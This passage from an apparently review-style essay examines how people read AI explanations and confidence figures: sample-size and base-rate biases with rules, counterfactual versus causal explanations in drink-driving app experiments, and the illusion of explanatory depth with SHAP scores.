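Workers' preferences were unrelated to the rules' confidence without the numbers, but correlated with it when the numbers were given (Kendall's τ = 0.24). The correlation with support did not differ reliably from zero either without the numbers (−0.07) or with them (−0.08). Fürnkranz and colleagues concluded that insensitivity to sample size affects how people read rules. Kliegr (2017) claims empirical evidence for this bias and only limited evidence for four others in *Effect of Cognitive Biases on Human Understanding of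 Rule-Based Machine Learning Models*, the doctoral thesis behind these experiments.

The result for confidence is convincing, since the same pairs produced no such correlation when the numbers were hidden. The result for support is much harder to interpret, because the paired rules differed so little in confidence. Kliegr and colleagues describe one pair in which the first rule had a confidence of 52.7 per cent and a support of 1.95 per cent, and the second had 52.1 and 25.9 per cent. In a database of 2,000 films, that means 39 right out of 74 against 518 right out of 995. No worker preferred the second rule, and one explained that "confidence is better". (Kliegr and colleagues write that the second rule also had slightly higher confidence, but their own figures show the reverse.)

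These workers may not have been wrong, since the Laplace estimate still puts the first rule ahead, by 52.6 to 52.1 per cent. The second rule's true success rate is probably between 49 and 55 per cent, while the first rule's could be between about 41 and 64. The larger sample makes the second rule's success rate more certain, but it doesn't give a reason to expect more correct predictions from that rule. With an average of five judgements per pair, "no worker" also refers to very few people.

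Pairs like this one can't show how much confidence a reader would give up for more support. Someone who picks 52.7 over 52.1 per cent may be breaking a tie, and might well choose 900 out of 1,000 over 2 out of 2. The experiment would have been more informative if it had included some pairs like the second.

Two other features of the experiment could have hidden an effect of support. In both pairs of rules for which the researchers give figures, the rule with higher confidence had lower support. If that was common, workers who valued both would have seemed indifferent to support, because the researchers correlated each measure with preference separately. The display also favoured confidence. In the example that Fürnkranz and colleagues print, each rule's confidence appears twice as a percentage, with an explanation, while the number of films appears only as a count, with no explanation of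 why it matters.

The design described in Kliegr's (2018) seminar slides, *Cognitive biases and interpretability of inductively learnt rules*, made it hard to detect bias. The researchers wanted pairs of equally good rules that differed in ways that would ideally not affect a perfectly rational reader. Kliegr also predicts that support will have no effect on preferences because people neglect sample size. If both a biased reader and a rational one would ignore support, finding that people ignore it wouldn't show whether they are biased.

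Many studies have a related problem. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, examined 39 studies that claimed to find biased behaviour and judged that only 10 had given participants enough information to support the claim. In Experiment 3, the question would have had a right answer if workers had been asked to bet on each rule's next prediction instead of judging the rule's plausibility.

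### A diagnostic problem in two formats

Base-rate neglect is a different bias, in which people give too little weight to how common something is. In a 1973 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told participants how many engineers and how many lawyers were in a group, then described one member picked at random. Participants judged the person's profession mostly from the description and made little use of these numbers.

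Medical tests provide the best-known examples. Suppose that 1 per cent of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80 per cent chance of a positive test, and a woman without it has a 9.6 per cent chance. How likely is a woman with a positive test to have cancer? Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

Pr(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

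The answer is about 8 per cent, though many people give a figure close to 80. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that the problem becomes much easier when people see it as counts from a single group, which they called natural frequencies:

- Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive.
- Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 test positive.

The answer is now 8 out of 103 (8 + 95), which is again about 8 per cent. The base rate needs no separate step, because the figures 8 and 95 already reflect how few of the women have cancer. Some counts still require that step, as when a reader is told that 80 out of every 100 women with cancer test positive and that 96 out of every 1,000 women without it do.

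Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled the results of 35 articles in a 2017 meta-analysis. On average, about 4 per cent of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems when they saw probabilities, and about 24 per cent did when they saw natural frequencies, a large improvement that still left most people without the right answer.

For simpler tasks, the evidence is mixed. A meta-analysis of health statistics found that health workers and consumers understood risks better when they were given as frequencies rather than percentages. But visitors to a health website were equally good at halving and tripling numbers in either format, and in another experiment American adults understood risks better as percentages.

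Counts can also mislead. UXmatters' *The Impact Number Formats Have on Judgment and Decision Making* (2011) describes research in which people compared a disease that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people with one that kills 24 out of 100. The second is almost twice as deadly, but people judged the danger by the number of deaths and not the size of the group. A reader of rules could make the same mistake by preferring a rule that is correct in 518 out of 995 predictions to one that is correct in 90 out of 100.

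### Engineers, lawyers and lift

Kliegr and colleagues apply base-rate neglect to rules with an invented example, in which a database of 1,000 people contains 18 engineers and 72 lawyers. One rule predicts that a person is an engineer and another that a person is a lawyer, and both have a confidence of 90 per cent. The rules differ in lift, which compares a rule's confidence with how common the predicted class is:

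lift = confidence / share of all cases in the class

engineer rule: 0.90 / 0.018 = 50

lawyer rule: 0.90 / 0.072 = 12.5

A person who meets the first rule's conditions is 50 times as likely to be an engineer as someone picked at random. For the lawyer rule, the ratio is 12.5. Kliegr and colleagues suggest that software should show and explain this ratio, called lift, so that readers don't overlook the base rate.

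The comparison with medical tests has an important limit, however, because a rule's confidence is already the probability of the class given the conditions. In the screening problem, the 80 per cent is the probability of a positive test *given cancer*, and the reader has to work out the probability of cancer given a positive test. Written as a rule, the problem would read "IF test is positive THEN cancer, confidence 8 per cent", and a reader who had never heard of base rates would get the right answer from it. Similarly, the predictions of "engineer" and "lawyer" are equally reliable, and it would be a mistake to trust the first more because of its lift.

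Lift is useful for measuring how much a rule's conditions add to the base rate. If 90 per cent of the people in a database were lawyers, a rule that predicted "lawyer" with 90 per cent confidence would have a lift of 1, and its conditions would add nothing. An analyst looking for new patterns would want to know that. But lift is a poor guide to reliability. In the mushroom records, 48.2 per cent of the mushrooms are poisonous, so no rule that predicts "poisonous" can have a lift above about 2.1. The foul-odor rule is never wrong in those records and has a lift of only about 2.1, while the lawyer rule has a lift of 12.5 and is wrong one time in ten.

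Ignoring the base rate would spoil a prediction in two situations. The first is when the rule has matched very few cases. With a small sample, the Laplace estimate of the rule's accuracy is pulled towards 50 per cent, which is too high for a rare class. A common variant, the m-estimate, is pulled towards the base rate instead. If a rule for engineers has been right in 2 cases out of 2, adding two imaginary cases at the base rate of 1.8 per cent gives (2 + 2 × 0.018) / 4, or about 51 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the Laplace estimate.

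The second situation arises when people use a rule where the class is more or less common than in the original data. Suppose an algorithm learns from 100 poisonous and 100 edible mushrooms, and finds a rule for "poisonous" that matches 90 of the poisonous ones and 10 of the edible ones. The rule's confidence is 90 per cent. In a wood where only 50 mushrooms in 1,000 are poisonous, the same rule would match 45 poisonous mushrooms and 95 edible ones, so its confidence would fall to 32 per cent. A forager who relied on the printed 90 per cent would be showing classic base-rate neglect, and natural frequencies would help her to see the mistake.

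Kliegr and colleagues also propose showing each class's share of the data beside a rule's confidence and support. In their example, a rule-learning program called EasyMiner, users have to calculate this share from a separate table. Showing it seems more useful than showing lift alone, because a reader who knows how common the class was in the data can ask whether it is as common where she plans to use the rule.

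The published review also corrects an earlier draft, which treated support as the base rate. The two are different quantities, so Experiment 3 provides no evidence about base-rate neglect.

### Why counts alone made soybean rules harder

Kliegr and colleagues recommended counts for rules as well, because natural frequencies had been successful, until a study with rules about soybean diseases gave the opposite result. S. Pagliaro ran the study for a 2020 master's thesis at Utrecht University. According to Kliegr and colleagues, participants read that 71 of the 631 observations in the data matched the rule's conditions, and that 55 of those 71 had the predicted disease, a root rot. Participants made more errors with these counts than with confidence and support shown as percentages, but Kliegr and colleagues do not say how many more.

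Pagliaro's explanation was that participants had to work out the ratios in their heads. This fits the difference between a medical test and a rule: natural frequencies spare the reader most of the calculation in the screening problem, but for a rule the software has already calculated the percentage, so replacing it with counts makes the reader redo the work. Few people can see at a glance that 55 out of 71 is 77 per cent, or that 55 out of 631 is 9 per cent.

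Converting the counts to a round total would make the rule's confidence easier to understand while misleading readers about its support. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage recommend totals such as 100 or 1,000, but "77 out of 100" would suggest that the rule had matched 100 plants when it had matched 71.

Kliegr and colleagues therefore propose a format that shows both the counts and the percentages. In their invented film example, the reader sees that 2 films match the rule's conditions and that the rule classifies both correctly, so its confidence is 2/2 = 100 per cent. The reader also sees that the database contains 200 films, so the rule's support is 2/200 = 1 per cent. For the soybean rule, the same format would give a confidence of 55/71 = 77 per cent and a support of 55/631 = 9 per cent.

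Kliegr and colleagues present this format only as a proposal and ask for a between-participants experiment to test it. There is some reason to doubt that it will cure insensitivity to sample size, because the workers in Experiment 3 saw a similar mixture of counts and percentages and still showed no preference for higher support. Kliegr and colleagues expect it only to reduce the bias. However, the new format labels the support and shows how to calculate it, which the example from Experiment 3 did not.

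A margin of error might work better, since it would show the effect of sample size in the figure people already look at. The soybean rule's confidence would appear as 77 per cent, with a range of roughly 66 to 86, and the film rule's as 100 per cent, with a range of 16 to 100. Kliegr and colleagues mention one type of rule list that already includes such intervals. But readers would have to understand what the range means, and an experiment would also be needed to test whether they do.

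Counts should be most helpful when evidence arrives in stages. If a rule is right in 9 cases out of 10 one month and 30 out of 60 the next, its overall record is 39 out of 70, or 56 per cent. Someone who saw only the percentages might average 90 and 50 and conclude that the rule was right 70 per cent of the time. In consumer research, people who received data in sequence updated their judgements more, and relatively more accurately, when they saw frequencies instead of percentages.

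### When the model reports its own confidence

Many systems show a confidence figure that the model calculates rather than one counted from past cases. A neural network, for example, can give a single patient a score of 0.80, which the software may display as "80% confident". The figure can be trusted only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of predictions with that score are right. Unlike a rule's confidence, which at least accurately describes the data it came from, a model's score may not correspond to any observed frequency.

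A display can express the same score as "The AI is 80% confident" or as "Out of 200 people like you, 160 will develop this side effect (80%)". The second version follows standard advice for communicating health risks and shows what the 80% is a percentage of. It is also a stronger claim. Before using it, a developer would have to decide which patients count as similar and check the model's predictions for them.

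In a recent experiment, researchers randomly assigned 104 people to see an AI system's uncertainty either as decimal numbers or as a traffic light while they answered customers' e-mails with reply modules that the system had ranked. The two groups found the work equally demanding, but their performance differed notably when the system made errors. An experimenter who tested the displays only on cases the system got right could have missed this difference.

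## Contrasts, causes and counterfactuals

A confidence figure indicates how far to trust a prediction, but it doesn't explain why the model made it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to one another. The review, which a journal published in 2019, highlights four findings that Miller thought most AI researchers did not know. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, pick a few causes out of many, care more about causes than about probabilities, and fit an explanation to the listener.

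### Four findings about everyday explanation

In their 2017 critique, Miller and colleagues called contrast perhaps the most important of these results. Philosophers call the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative someone expected the "foil". Miller illustrates the idea with a program that classifies insects and spiders from simplified descriptions. If it labels a picture "fly", someone who expected "beetle" needs to hear that the animal has five eyes, because the program's beetles have two. Someone who expected "bee" needs to hear that it has two wings, not four. Its six legs don't explain the label to either person, since beetles and bees also have six, but they would help someone who expected a spider.

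Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. People who described the robots mentioned more features, while those who explained concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories. The explanation task is fairly close to explaining a classifier's output. Philosophers still dispute whether every why-question implies a contrast. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that people who are merely curious want the plain causal story, and that they ask for contrasts when something surprises them.

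Finding the foil is a practical problem for software because a user may type only "why?". Reading the question as "why this rather than anything else?" doesn't help much because, as the philosopher Peter Lipton argued, answering that would mean giving all the causes.

Hilton and co-workers studied how people choose among causes by describing an accident on an icy road. The ice had formed after someone deliberately sprayed the road, after someone accidentally left water on it, or after a storm. People rated the deliberate act as a better explanation than the accidental one, and the accidental one as better than the storm. Ice caused the accident in every version, so people were not ranking the causes by physical effect.

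The finding about probability combines two claims, the first better supported than the second. The first is that people don't always think the most probable explanation is the best one. Miller cites Lombrozo's work on simple causes and McClure and Hilton's experiments on explanations of ordinary actions. In those experiments, people tended to rate a goal combined with a precondition (such as being hungry and having money) as more probable than the goal alone, but they preferred the goal alone as the explanation. The second claim is that statistics don't satisfy people unless a cause comes with them. Miller cites no experiment for this and gives only the example of a student who asks why she got 50 per cent and won't be content to hear that most students did.

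A statistical generalisation can be the cause of a machine learning model's behaviour. In a dialogue that Miller invented, the classifier is asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and the answer is that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled as spiders. That pattern is why the program behaves as it does. A reader who finds the answer unsatisfying may want to know about spiders rather than about the program.

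Slugoski and co-workers showed that people also consider what the listener knows when they explain something. Participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone at school, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some partners supposedly knew about George and others about the circumstances of the fight. Participants chose causes that they thought their partner had not heard. Mueller and colleagues add that explaining something a listener already understands may lead her to think, wrongly, that she hasn't understood it. Most explanation software has no record of what its reader knows, so it can't make this adjustment.

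### A refused loan

A foil is a different *outcome*, such as an approved loan, whereas a counterfactual explanation names a different *input*.

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan only if it is no more than a quarter of the applicant's yearly income. A woman who earns $40,000 asks for $15,000, and the model rejects her. The bank could give her a causal explanation, "You were refused because you asked for $15,000", or a counterfactual one, "If you had asked for $10,000, you would have been approved". She already knew the figure in the causal explanation, but the counterfactual lets her infer that her limit is at least $10,000 and below $15,000. She would still need several such statements, including the equally true "If you had earned $60,000, you would have been approved", to work out that the limit is a quarter of income.

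Researchers have published over 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, but there is little evidence about which ones help. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers in which 21 per cent included any test on users and about 7 per cent tested specific properties of the method. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* gives about 7 per cent as the share of methods tested on users at all, but this appears to be the figure for tests of specific properties. It adds that even fewer studies ask people to produce their own counterfactuals.

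### Which alternatives come to mind

Psychologists have asked people to come up with their own counterfactuals, mostly about accidents. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story about a man who died when a teenager on drugs drove into his car. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had left early. Participants imagined being his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to change whatever was exceptional in their version, which was not simply the least probable event in the story. When they imagined being the teenager's relatives instead, they more often changed what the teenager did.

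When people imagine how an outcome could have been different, they also prefer to change what someone could control. Girotto and co-workers described a man who came home too late to save his wife, after stopping at a bar and meeting three delays he hadn't chosen, such as heavy traffic. People overwhelmingly imagined him not stopping at the bar, wherever the stop came in the sequence and whether or not it was normal for him.

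Recent events seem easier to change than earlier ones. In a study by Dale Miller and Gunasegaram, people playing a teacher chose easier exam questions if the students had already studied than if they had not yet started. The researchers interpret this to mean that the last event seems the changeable one, so a teacher who acts last expects more blame for a hard exam.

Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, drew on research into human reasoning to argue that some counterfactuals help people understand a system more than others. When people imagine how things could have been different, they tend to change events that were controllable, recent or exceptional. The preference for controllable events carries over best to explanations of models, since a loan applicant can ask for a smaller loan but can't become younger. Recency often has no equivalent, because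 the features in a loan application usually have no order in time. Exceptionality is a doubtful guide, because a value that is unusual for an applicant may hardly affect the model's output.

Mandel and Lehman found that people who explain what caused a crash tend to name the drunk driver, while people who imagine how it might not have happened tend to mention taking another way home. The counterfactuals that come naturally to people are often about how to prevent an outcome. They are more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to do next than to one who wants to know which factor the model weighted most heavily.

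### Predicting a drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues ran one of the few experiments to compare counterfactual explanations with both causal explanations and no explanation. They presented the task to 127 people as a test of SafeLimit, an app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app's predictions came from a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty.

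Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual, for instance that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations, and filled in rating scales at the end. (The paper describes the assignment to groups both as random and as "in fixed order".)

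| Group | Correct predictions, all 80 cases | Satisfaction, out of 40 | Trust, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group gave much higher ratings than the causal group but did not predict reliably better. Compared with the control group, it predicted better but did not give reliably higher ratings. Someone who had only the ratings would have concluded that counterfactuals were clearly better than causal explanations and perhaps no better than no explanation.

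The differences in accuracy are small. With counterfactual explanations, participants gave about two more correct answers in every 40 than with no explanation, and about one more than with causal explanations. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a real advantage of one answer in 40.

Warren and colleagues suggest that people disliked the causal explanations because they added nothing to the table of figures already on the screen, whereas a counterfactual supplied a new value. If so, the explanations differed in how much information they gave as well as in kind. "John is over the limit because he drank more than 3 units" would be a fairer comparison, since it is causal and gives the reader as much information as the counterfactual.

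People in the experiment also predicted better when the question concerned a category (gender or stomach) than when it concerned a quantity (units, weight or time), and they improved between the first 40 cases and the second 40 only for categories. Warren and colleagues propose that people might understand advice to move a credit score from "bad" to "good" better than advice to move it from 3.4 to 4.6. But the advantage of categories did not depend reliably on which explanation people saw, or whether they saw one, so it seems to come from how people learn from cases and is weak evidence about counterfactuals.

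The choice of cases offers a simpler explanation. The researchers picked cases in which changing one feature would reverse the app's answer. The formula gives a woman a higher alcohol level than an otherwise identical man, so every gender case had to be either a woman over the limit or a man under it. In the second half, the question named the feature to consider, so anyone who had noticed this pattern could get all the gender cases right while ignoring the other four features. This shortcut doesn't work for weight, because a person of 75 kg may be over the limit in one case and under it in another.

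### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

People already know something about alcohol when they open such an app. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) tested how much this matters by giving some participants SafeLimit and others ChemSafe, an invented app that classifies chemicals as safe or unsafe to handle. ChemSafe used the same cases with new labels, so that a full or empty stomach became a "PNEC rating" of EC10 or EC50. The logic stayed the same, but ChemSafe participants had no everyday knowledge to rely on.

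Each person saw 16 cases with the app's answer and either a counterfactual or a causal explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then saw 16 new cases without answers or explanations. In the table, accuracy means agreement with the app, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Experiment | People | Task for the new cases | App's answers | Accuracy, alcohol | Accuracy, chemicals | Rated more helpful | More accurate |
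|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | Predict the app | Correct | 66% | 56% | Counterfactual | No difference |
| 2 | 173 | Make own decision | Correct | 63% | 57% | Counterfactual, but not reliably | Counterfactual |
| 3a | 184 | Predict the app | All wrong | 42% | 52% | No difference | No difference |
| 3b | 186 | Make own decision | All wrong | 43% | 53% | No difference | No difference |

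Experiment 1 replicated the earlier study's main result. People rated counterfactuals as more helpful, but seeing them did not improve their predictions of what the app would do. This time, they rated each explanation as they read it. The counterfactuals said only that someone would have been over the limit with "more" units, so they gave less extra information than the one about John, which specified 3 units.

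In Experiment 2, participants imagined that the figures described themselves and said whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. Counterfactuals now produced more accurate decisions. Celar and Byrne suggest that this is because people use counterfactuals to plan, and they are somewhat reassured that preference matched accuracy.

Another possible reason is that mentioning the danger matters more than the form of the explanation. Counterfactuals helped more when the app's answer was good news, and causal explanations helped more when it was bad news. In both situations, the better explanation mentioned the bad outcome, either as a fact ("was over the limit") or as a possibility ("would have been over the limit"). The researchers also did not test whether the advantage of counterfactuals was larger in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1. The participants in Experiment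 2 were 11 years older on average, and the analysis left out 49 people with strong views against drink-driving or handling chemicals.

In Experiments 3a and 3b, Celar and Byrne reversed all of the app's answers and explanations, and the preference for counterfactuals disappeared. On questions about alcohol, people agreed with the app less often than chance, because they relied on what they knew about drinking rather than the 16 wrong answers they had just seen.

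If people predict the right answer whatever the app has been doing, part of their 66 per cent success with a correct app in Experiment 1 came from knowing about alcohol. The chemical version is a better test of what they learned, and there they got about nine of 16 answers right, when guessing would have given eight. None of the four experiments had a group without explanations, so even that small gain may have come from seeing the app's answers rather than from the explanations.

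Other experiments that Warren and colleagues review give mixed results. In one, people used an app that advised on insulin doses. Those who saw contrastive rules said they understood the system better than people who saw no explanation, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. In another, people performed better with "what if" explanations than with none, but not appreciably better than with other kinds. Counterfactuals may also take more effort than causal statements. When people hear a counterfactual, they look at pictures of both the facts and the alternative, whereas when they hear a causal statement, they look at a single picture.

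### From human habit to design

Miller argues that how people explain things to each other is a good starting point for designing AI explanations. It is surely a good source of ideas. But to infer that a system that explains things as people do will help them understand it, we must also assume that people explain things this way because it produces understanding. Miller's own review gives reasons to doubt that assumption.

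People also use explanations to persuade and to assign blame. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the designer wants people "to act in some positive way". A system built on that advice would give more plausible but less correct explanations. Explaining can also interfere with learning. Williams and colleagues asked some people to explain why examples belonged to their categories and others to think aloud. The explainers did better on cases that fitted the general pattern and worse on the exceptions.

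People don't clearly favour counterfactuals when they explain events. When people reflected on an imagined bad event, they produced twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual ones. A designer who copied them would mostly offer causal explanations, which SafeLimit users rated lowest.

An explanation can also have the right form and convey nothing. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) argues that counterfactual explanations follow Miller's principles, above all contrast, but according to its subtitle they also "produce adversarial examples in deep neural networks". An adversarial example is an input with a change that alters the model's output but is so slight that a person would think it meaningless. Changing a few pixels in an image, for instance, might switch the model's label from "fly" to "bee". This provides a contrast with very little change, but it would teach a reader nothing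 about the insects' wings.

Selection carries a more serious risk. Suppose the bank's model also counts the applicant's postcode against her. It may still be true that she would have been approved if she had asked for $10,000. An explanation based on that fact gives the cause she can control, as a person's explanation might, but leaves out the postcode, which she or a regulator would most want to know about.

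Kulesza and co-workers varied the accuracy and completeness of explanations for song recommendations and measured how well people understood why the system had recommended a song. Explanations that were both accurate and complete worked best, though they took more effort, and completeness mattered more than accuracy. People liked accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. The researchers still advised designers not to overwhelm users, so the experiment supports giving more causes than people usually give, but not every cause.

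Miller would reply that nobody can absorb a complete explanation, and that a person who names a foil is pointing to the part of the model she doesn't understand. This is a good defence of contrast, but a weaker one of the other ways people select causes. The difference between a refusal and an approval is a fact about the model, so if the postcode made the difference, a contrastive explanation should include it. When people select causes for being deliberate, unusual or controllable, their choice reflects what interests them, and the model may give those causes little weight.

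Lombrozo and Liquin (2023), in *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, defend selectivity more broadly. They review evidence that people find explanations more satisfying when they expect to learn something useful from them, and argue that this helps people learn about a complex world, though these expectations are imperfect. People develop their sense of which causes are worth knowing over a lifetime of everyday experience, and it may be less useful for understanding a model that relies on patterns no person would look for.

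A system could also select a few causes and let the user ask for more. In Miller's invented dialogue, the user asks why the animal is a spider and not a beetle, then how the program counted its legs, and then how it knows that spiders have eight. This works if the user can tell what is missing, but the loan applicant has no reason to ask about her postcode. The bank could instead show her several counterfactuals about different features, including one about where she lives. But many developers restrict their methods to changes the applicant could realistically make, and a method that treated her address as fixed would never show her the counterfactual about where she lives.

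## Feeling that one understands and being able to show it

Users of the drink-driving app rated counterfactual explanations above causal ones, but counterfactual explanations did not make them reliably better at predicting the app's output. Psychologists had already found a similar gap between how well people think they understand everyday objects and how well they can explain them.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

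Most people believe they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations for four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower.

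To check whether being tested lowers people's confidence in any kind of knowledge, Rozenblit and Keil compared mechanisms with facts (such as national capitals), film plots and procedures (such as cooking pasta). The illusion was much smaller for facts and plots and absent for procedures, as Silk-Eglit and Kurtz report in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (2011). People seem to be especially bad at judging how well they understand causes.

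*Broad effects of shallow understanding* lists several possible reasons why people overestimate their understanding. They may look at an object's visible parts and forget the hidden ones, mistake knowing what it does for knowing how it works, or count knowledge they could look up as knowledge they have. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that this last mistake will get worse as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to find. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists, too, may feel they understand something when they don't.

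Part of the effect may come from how people interpret the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a speaker usually wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. If participants first rated their ability to use a zip and later their knowledge of its mechanism, their ratings would have dropped even though the first ones weren't wrong. Rozenblit and Keil trained participants to use the scale, which should have reduced this problem.

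The lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate, either. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand something unrelated. Trying to explain something may therefore make people humbler in general instead of showing them a particular gap in what they know.

### Feature scores for loan applications

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues adapted the procedure to SHAP explanations of a model that predicted whether borrowers would miss a payment. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven features, including credit history and number of dependants. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with values that raised the predicted risk shaded red and values that lowered it shaded blue. The predicted risk started at 32 per cent, and for one borrower, having three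 or more dependants lowered it by seven percentage points.

The researchers expected an illusion because these scores look simple but don't show how the features interact. A reader who can name the features, and has seen how they affected the model's output in a few cases, may think she knows how the model works in general.

The researchers recruited 40 people through a university, and a moderator supervised them by video call. Another 107, recruited online, worked alone. On the rating scale, 1 meant being able to name the model's features, 4 meant understanding their relative importance, and 7 meant also understanding the effect of each value and how features interact. The online participants first looked at predictions without explanations. Everyone then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model worked, answered eight questions about its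 predictions and saw their results.

| Average rating of own understanding, out of 7 | Supervised (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only predictions | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63 per cent of the supervised participants and 72 per cent of the online ones rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The lower ratings were justified, since the two groups answered an average of 2.85 and 2.66 questions correctly, respectively, when guessing would have given about 1.9.

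Writing an explanation reliably lowered ratings only in the supervised group, who spent nearly 11 minutes on it, compared with under 7 minutes for the online group. The online participants hardly changed their ratings until they saw their results. In Rozenblit and Keil's account, people find out that they understand less than they thought when they try to explain. A drop that comes only after seeing results is weaker evidence for the illusion, because almost anyone would lower her rating after learning that she got three answers out of eight right.

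The study also doesn't show that the SHAP scores caused much of the overconfidence. The online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation, so the average participant already claimed to know how important the features were relative to one another. Ratings rose by only 0.42 after the explanations. Some of that increase may have come from spending longer with the model, since the explanations always came second. The increase may also have been justified by better understanding, because the researchers tested predictions only once, after the explanations. A comparison group that kept seeing predictions without explanations would have settled both whether the explanations caused the increase and whether it was justified.

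Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked. Their comments suggest that false beliefs form when people notice striking cases and remember them as general rules. One participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, a rule based on only a few features.

### Predicting an AI and deciding for oneself

Forward simulation tests ability instead of asking for an opinion, but few people use an AI system to predict what it will do. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared forward simulation with a more realistic task. Participants saw pictures of 24 meals, and the question for each was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75 per cent of the meals. It explained half of its answers by showing four similar meals and the other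 half by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

In one experiment, 183 people saw the correct answer and predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people saw the AI's answer and explanation, and then decided for themselves.

| | Four similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI:** correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred this kind of explanation | 62% | 38% |
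| **Deciding for oneself:** correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this kind of explanation | 37% | 63% |

People preferred the similar meals when they were predicting the AI's answers and the ingredients when they were making their own decisions. Accuracy was the same with both explanations in the first experiment, so researchers could not have predicted from it that the similar meals would help people reject wrong answers in the second. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of both simplified tasks and ratings. They suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanations, while people making a decision can choose how much attention to give them. When 11 other people thought aloud while making their own decisions, eight preferred the similar meals, perhaps because talking made them pay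 attention, but 11 people are too few to be sure.

The conclusion about prediction tasks is broader than the evidence supports, because participants could have done well on this one without understanding the AI. They could see the correct answer, and the AI gave that answer three times out of four. Anyone who always predicted that the AI would be correct would have scored 75 per cent, whereas participants scored 64 per cent. Hase and Bansal's precaution of using cases on which the model is right half the time would have removed this shortcut. Performance on a better prediction task might have predicted the results of the second experiment.

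People who saw explanations trusted the AI more and found it more helpful than the 19 people who saw only its answers, and they were also more accurate (74 per cent against 68 per cent). The ratings were misleading only when people compared the two kinds of explanation, and that choice made little difference overall. With an AI that is right three times out of four, the figures in the table average about 74 per cent for similar meals and 73 per cent for ingredients. The preference for ingredients would do more harm with an AI that made more mistakes, or more serious ones.

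### Correct highlighting and accurate predictions

To test whether more correct explanations produce better understanding, Baer and colleagues designed a prediction task with no such shortcut. Each curve varied at random, except for a short stretch where the researchers had added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B). The random peaks and valleys were about as large, so participants needed the highlighting to find the stretch that determined the class. They then had to notice whether it contained a peak or a valley. To make an explanation less correct, the researchers shifted the highlighting sideways so that part of it covered a neighbouring stretch unrelated to the class.

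| Overlap of highlighting with the true stretch | People | Correct predictions | Standard deviation, in points | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The researchers treated a loss of 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20, as large enough to matter. Accuracy was reliably lower with 70 or 55 per cent overlap than with full overlap. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent overlap was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the true loss could be large enough to matter or zero. The researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points between 70 and 55 per cent overlap.

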